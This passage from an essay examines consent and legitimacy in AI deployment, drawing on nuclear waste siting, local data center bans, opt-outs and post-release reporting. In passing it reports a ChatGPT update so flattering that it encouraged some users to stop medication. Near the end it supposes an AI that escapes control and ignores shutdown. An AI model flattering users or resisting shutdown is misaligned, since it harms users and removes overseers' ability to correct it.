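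Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that the Axios article had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they were automating the same work as Anthropic. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with that criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

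The original Axios story relied on unnamed people for its account of opinion inside Anthropic, but its quotations from Amodei are on the record. They include a remark in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions, and the distinction between governing and completing a task fits most of the quotations.

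The distinction gets harder to apply as AI takes on larger tasks. A patient who lets a machine choose her dose has consented, and she can change her mind. A parliament that lets a machine rank hospital waiting lists has authorized it, and can withdraw that authority as long as someone still knows how to do the work. If companies keep selling systems that do each job better until no official can manage without them, people will have acquiesced in being governed by AI without anyone deciding on it. *AGI and Democracy* calls this "an absent-minded walk down a political primrose path", and argues from decades of experience with automation that people who are supposed to step in at critical moments usually fail to. The executives all promised to keep humans in control, but that doesn't prevent this outcome unless someone outside the companies can refuse the next step.

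In his reply, which Castro quotes, Amodei also wrote that people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to gain efficiency or security. He was writing about rule by machines, but the principle seems to apply more broadly. The argument from cures and growth is largely about efficiency, and the argument from authoritarian rivals is about security. If these arguments can't justify letting AI govern people without their authorization, they also can't justify letting a company impose a grave risk on them without it.

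## What is owed to people who still object

Suppose a legislature entitled to decide for everyone at risk has authorized an AI deployment after a fair debate. People who opposed it must usually put up with the result, but they have not consented to it, and the majority still has some duties to them. How much a given remedy helps depends on why a person objects.

| What the majority might owe | If she objects to the terms | If she objects to the risk | If she objects on principle |
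|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | She learns which terms are still negotiable | She can check the evidence | She learns whether officials understood her, though they won't persuade her |
| An opt-out | She can refuse a bad deal | It helps only if the danger stays with users | She can keep out of it, though others carry on |
| Exemption from taking part | It helps little, since she wants better terms | It helps little, since she faces the same danger | She doesn't have to assist in what she thinks is wrong |
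| Compensation | It may settle the dispute | It can cover injury or lost income, but not her death | It leaves the objection untouched and may insult her |
| A local veto | Her town can bargain | Her town can keep out local hazards | The project may simply move elsewhere |
| Power to contest | She can seek better terms | She can bring new evidence | She can try to win a later vote |
| A date for reconsideration | Both sides must renegotiate | Officials must look at what has happened since | Supporters must win again |

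### Reasons and exemptions

The easiest thing for the majority to give people who still object is an explanation of its reasons. When an American agency makes a binding rule, it must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down the rule if it doesn't. The AI companies that signed the voluntary accord in September 2026 took on no comparable duty to the public. The answer also has to address what the person said. An official who answers a religious objection with more safety data doesn't do this. It would be more honest to tell the objector that the state can't ban a technology on religious grounds, and to explain how she can avoid having to use it.

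An exemption releases someone from a duty that others still have, as when a country excuses pacifists from military service. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that American employers must accommodate a worker's religious practice unless this would impose a substantial cost on the business. A teacher who believes on religious grounds that a machine must not counsel children could therefore ask her school to excuse her from using one. An atheist colleague with an equally deep moral conviction may qualify too, but a colleague with a political objection probably won't. This difference is hard to defend as fair, because all three would be taking part in something they think is wrong.

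### Why compensation can insult

In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of part of central Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community. About 51 percent said yes. When the researchers added that the government would pay each resident several thousand dollars a year, only about 25 percent said yes. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had displaced people's sense of civic duty. Some residents who had been willing to accept a burden for the country did not want to be paid for agreeing to it.

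An offer of money can insult a principled objector because it treats her conviction as a bargaining position, and if she accepts, other people will conclude that it was one. But she may still have ordinary losses. If she is a translator who loses her work to the AI system, the government can owe her retraining or income support whatever she thinks about AI. This support is for the lost job, so officials shouldn't make it depend on her dropping her objection or describe it as her share of the system's benefits.

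### Where an opt-out exists

The Swiss citizens' assembly wanted everyone to remain free not to use AI. This freedom is worth having for an objector only if she can avoid the system and its effects, and can bear the consequences of doing so.

| Deployment | Current law or practice | Can an objector avoid it? | Cost of trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of one's work as training data | EU law lets copyright holders reserve their work from commercial data mining, and developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for respecting this | Partly. A reservation doesn't remove work from models that companies have already trained | Technical effort, and perhaps fewer readers |
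| Assistants built into common software | Microsoft lets people switch off its Copilot assistant in Word, and has offered existing home subscribers a cheaper plan without it | Mostly at home, but often not at work | A few minutes at home, or possibly a job |
| Automated decisions on jobs or benefits | EU law restricts significant decisions made solely by machine, with exceptions. California will require many businesses to offer an opt-out or a human appeal from January 2027 | Partly. A human may just confirm the machine's answer | Delay, or giving up the job or benefit |
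| Driverless cars on public roads | In August 2023, California regulators voted 3–1 to let two companies expand paid rides in San Francisco over the city's objections | She can refuse to ride, but not to share the street | Staying off the roads |
| Frontier model development | California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but gives individuals no right to be left out | No | She can't buy her way out at any price |

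Even the easier opt-outs have gaps. Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it had hidden the cheaper plan from about 2.7 million customers. If a person switches off her own assistant, a colleague's may still summarize her emails. For writers, a refusal often comes too late. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded. The money compensates authors for past copying, but an author who never wanted a machine to learn from her novel can't use it to undo the training.

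The word "solely" weakens the EU rule on automated decisions, because an employer can have a manager approve each recommendation without reading it. The EU's top court narrowed this gap in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. An applicant still has to find out how heavily the lender relied on the score.

An opt-out works best when the user bears most of the effects, which is also when the user's own consent can justify most of what happens. Objectors to driverless cars and frontier models need some other protection.

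### Nuclear waste in Sweden and Nevada

A local veto protects people who can't avoid a facility once it's built. Sweden and the United States have tried to bury spent nuclear fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years, but they treated local refusal very differently.

Swedish municipalities can veto a nuclear waste repository. The government can override the veto only if the project is of the utmost national importance and no suitable site is available in a more willing municipality. In the 1990s, the nuclear industry's waste company, SKB, asked municipalities to volunteer. Two in the north held referendums, and SKB left both after about 71 percent of voters in Storuman (1995) and 54 percent in Malå (1997) said no.

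It then studied places that already had nuclear plants, and in 2009 chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, over Oskarshamn. Shortly before that, the industry agreed to invest up to 2 billion kronor (about $250 million at the time) in the two municipalities, with three-quarters going to the one that did not get the repository. A national waste fund also paid for the municipalities to hire their own experts. Östhammar's council voted 38 to 7 to accept the repository in October 2020, the government approved it in January 2022, and construction began in January 2025.

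Congress chose the American site. In 1987 it dropped the other two candidates, in Texas and Washington State, and told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants. Congress offered Nevada $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, in exchange for giving up its right to object, but Nevada refused. The governor formally objected in April 2002, but the law let Congress override him with a simple majority in each house. The House voted 306 to 117 to do so in May, and the Senate followed in July after a 60–39 procedural vote.

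Nevada then fought the Yucca Mountain project in court and in Congress, where its senator Harry Reid became majority leader in 2007. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the license application in 2010, and Congress stopped the funding. The government had spent about $15 billion, and the site has never received any waste.

Two cases can't show that asking permission works better than overriding refusal. Östhammar was used to nuclear power, and Nevada might have lost if Reid had represented another state. But Congress's override didn't settle the matter, because the project would take decades and a determined state had many later chances to stop it.

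A willing host may also be poor or dependent. Forsmark's nuclear plant had been a major employer in Östhammar for decades, so refusing its owners would have been harder there than in Storuman. The worry is greater for the Skull Valley Band of Goshutes, a tribe of about 120 people in Utah, whose leaders agreed in 1997 to store spent fuel on their reservation. Hazardous-waste sites and a military testing ground already surrounded the land, and the band had few other ways to earn money. Some members opposed the deal, and the federal government blocked it in 2006.

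A rule that poor communities may never accept such offers would be patronizing. Their agreement is more convincing if they would have decent schools and clinics either way, can pay for independent advice and can withdraw until late in the process. The way Sweden divided the money also helped, because Östhammar stood to gain less if it was chosen for the repository than if it was not.

A local veto also belongs to a place, while a formal minority veto depends on how many voters share an objection. Östhammar got a repository even though seven councillors voted no and some residents agreed with them.

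### Local votes on data centers

American towns began using similar powers against AI data centers on a large scale in 2026. Early in the year, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures. On November 3, voters decided 41 and chose to limit or oppose data centers in 40, according to Ballotpedia's count in Greenwood (2026), *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. The consulting firm Redbud counted 45 measures and also found only one exception. The results fit polls in which most Americans opposed having a data center nearby.

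The measures varied in strength. Greenwood's list includes five full bans, 12 partial bans, three six-month moratoriums in Maine and two advisory votes in Illinois. Ohio had 21 of the contests. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only centers using more than 25 megawatts, and that a Wisconsin community will require voter approval for any development costing over $450 million.

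The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where voters rejected stricter reviews of large developments by 325 to 105. The measure also covered other industries and would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building there, though headlines called the result a vote in favor of data centers. The mayor said the reviews would have been too expensive for a small city.

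Harwood's residents also had little say in the original decision. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer* that the mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company in July 2025. Michael Swartz, who campaigned for the reviews, said residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September. Applied Digital says it holds town halls and public forums well beyond what the law requires. Whichever account is fairer, a town with three weeks' notice has hardly consented, whereas Östhammar had years of studies before it voted.

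Councils and counties have also acted without referendums. Chang (2026) reported in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* that the vast majority of the bans and moratoriums since 2023 dated from 2026, and that some communities used the pause to negotiate benefits. By October, almost 500 towns, cities and counties had a ban or moratorium, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that states are unlikely to override these communities the way some have overridden local limits on housing, because data centers are so unpopular.

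These vetoes have so far done little to slow the industry. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked individual projects and found that only about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoriums were likely to face delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Many moratoriums did not match a project's site, permit or timing. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to come online nationwide in 2027. It published its analysis in October, before the November votes, so the delays may have grown since.

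Bans can also push data centers toward places with less power to refuse them. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, found that rural areas were attracting more of the new facilities but had passed fewer of the bans. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, quotes Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter, who said developers were choosing "marginalized and predominantly Black communities". If each town has a veto but some lack the means to use it, the burden falls on those towns.

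A local ban is a real remedy for people who object to noise, water use or electricity bills. It does much less for someone who fears superintelligence or thinks it is wrong to build it, because the company can train the same model in another county.

### Losing and accepting the result

Even with these protections, some people will have to live with a decision they opposed. Political scientists call their willingness to accept it as fairly made "losers' consent." A person can agree that she lost fairly without giving anyone permission, so this isn't consent in the strict sense.

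*Losers' Consent* (2005), by Christopher Anderson, André Blais and colleagues, compared voters on the winning and losing sides of elections in many democracies. Losers were generally less satisfied with democracy and trusted government less. The gap tended to be smaller where parties shared power and larger in new democracies, where voters had less practice at losing. People who lost repeatedly became more discontented than people who lost once. Losing an election is easier to bear because there will be another one, so these findings may not apply to an AI deployment that nobody can reverse.

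In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could make losing a vote easier to accept. They asked 181 American crowd-workers to vote on three proposals, including a $30 federal minimum wage and the use of race and gender in hiring. Before voting, about half had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. After voting, about half saw a display that arranged interviewees by their predicted support for the proposal, and could listen to recordings of them describing their experiences. The four groups, of 42 to 48 people each, covered every combination of interview and display. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them and answered questions about whether it was fair.

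Among people who had not given an interview, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations. If trust follows a bell curve, the average person who saw the display trusted the outcome more than about three-quarters of those who didn't. Understanding of the decision rose by 0.77. Willingness to abide by it rose by 0.34 and the feeling of being heard by 0.29, but the evidence for both effects is weaker (p = 0.06 for each). People became more accepting of the decision, though the display had no clear effect on their support for the policies themselves.

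The interview made people feel more heard by 0.51 standard deviations, but it also seems to have made them harder to win over. The display raised interviewees' trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If so, a company that consults objectors at length and then ignores them may leave them angrier than if it had never asked.

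### Legitimacy that people perceive and legitimacy that a decision deserves

The decisions in the experiment were staged. Each participant saw a set of profiles that mostly disagreed with them about the higher minimum wage. The researchers had a good reason for this, since they wanted everyone to experience losing. But it means the display increased people's trust in a majority that the researchers had arranged for them.

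Perceived legitimacy is therefore different from the legitimacy a decision deserves. A government could use such a display to explain a fair vote, and a company could use it to make its own choice look like a fair vote. Losers can also reject a fair result because nobody showed them how it was reached. Participants who saw no display had good reason to be suspicious, and one told the researchers "it's rigged". Some of the trust the display added was thus a sensible response to more information, or to what looked like more information.

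A better test would use both honest and rigged procedures and give participants a way to check them. If trust rose only for the honest procedures, the display would be helping people judge legitimacy, but if trust rose equally for both, the display would be a tool for producing acquiescence. Until somebody runs that test, a rise in trust is weak evidence that objectors received what they were owed.

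### Withdrawing permission after release

A patient can withdraw consent to surgery while the surgeon can still stop. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, a proposal they first published in 2025. They argue that people must continue to consent for as long as they are governed, and that they need a way to revoke that consent. Most attempts to make AI democratic give the public an advisory role before release and no role afterward.

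One proposal would let anyone affected by a system, including people who don't use it, report a bad experience to an administrator, who would look for patterns across many reports and act on them. It is modeled on the American database of suspected vaccine side effects. Doctors had noticed cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and analysis of reports in the database helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men.

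In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Dai and colleagues point out that this problem was unusually easy to turn into a popular post. A less entertaining fault that harmed only a few people might have gone unnoticed.

Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users seriously harms one in 10,000 of them each month, and one in 20 of those people files a report. The administrator would receive about 500 reports a month. If it needed 30 to recognize a pattern, it could do so in about two days, after about 600 people had been harmed. That is bad, but far better than letting the harm continue for a year.

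Whoever administers the reports still has to act on them. A company that collects reports about its own product can fix the product quickly, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside body is more independent but can't change the product. A regulator that can suspend a system would combine independence with the power to act. In October 2023, a California regulator suspended the permits of Cruise, one of the two driverless taxi companies in San Francisco, after a car dragged a pedestrian.

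Reporting malfunctions does little for principled objectors, who oppose the system even when it works as intended. A date for reconsideration would help them more. If a license expires after two years instead of being permanent, supporters have to win a new vote to continue the system, rather than objectors having to win one to stop it. New York put a time limit on a restriction instead in July 2026, when it paused state environmental permits for up to a year for most new data centers of at least 50 megawatts. According to MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*, officials are using the time to write environmental standards and protections for electricity customers. When the pause ends, people who object to the terms on which data centers are built may be satisfied, but people who object to AI itself will have to make their case again.

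Objecting after release can change the outcome only if somebody can still stop the system. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, and a regulator who withdraws permission can't recall them. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who used to do a machine's job can't quickly switch the machine off. If a system escaped human control, an order to shut it down might have no effect, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to report the harm. For deployments like these, people have to be able to object before release, and sometimes before training begins, for their objections to make a difference.
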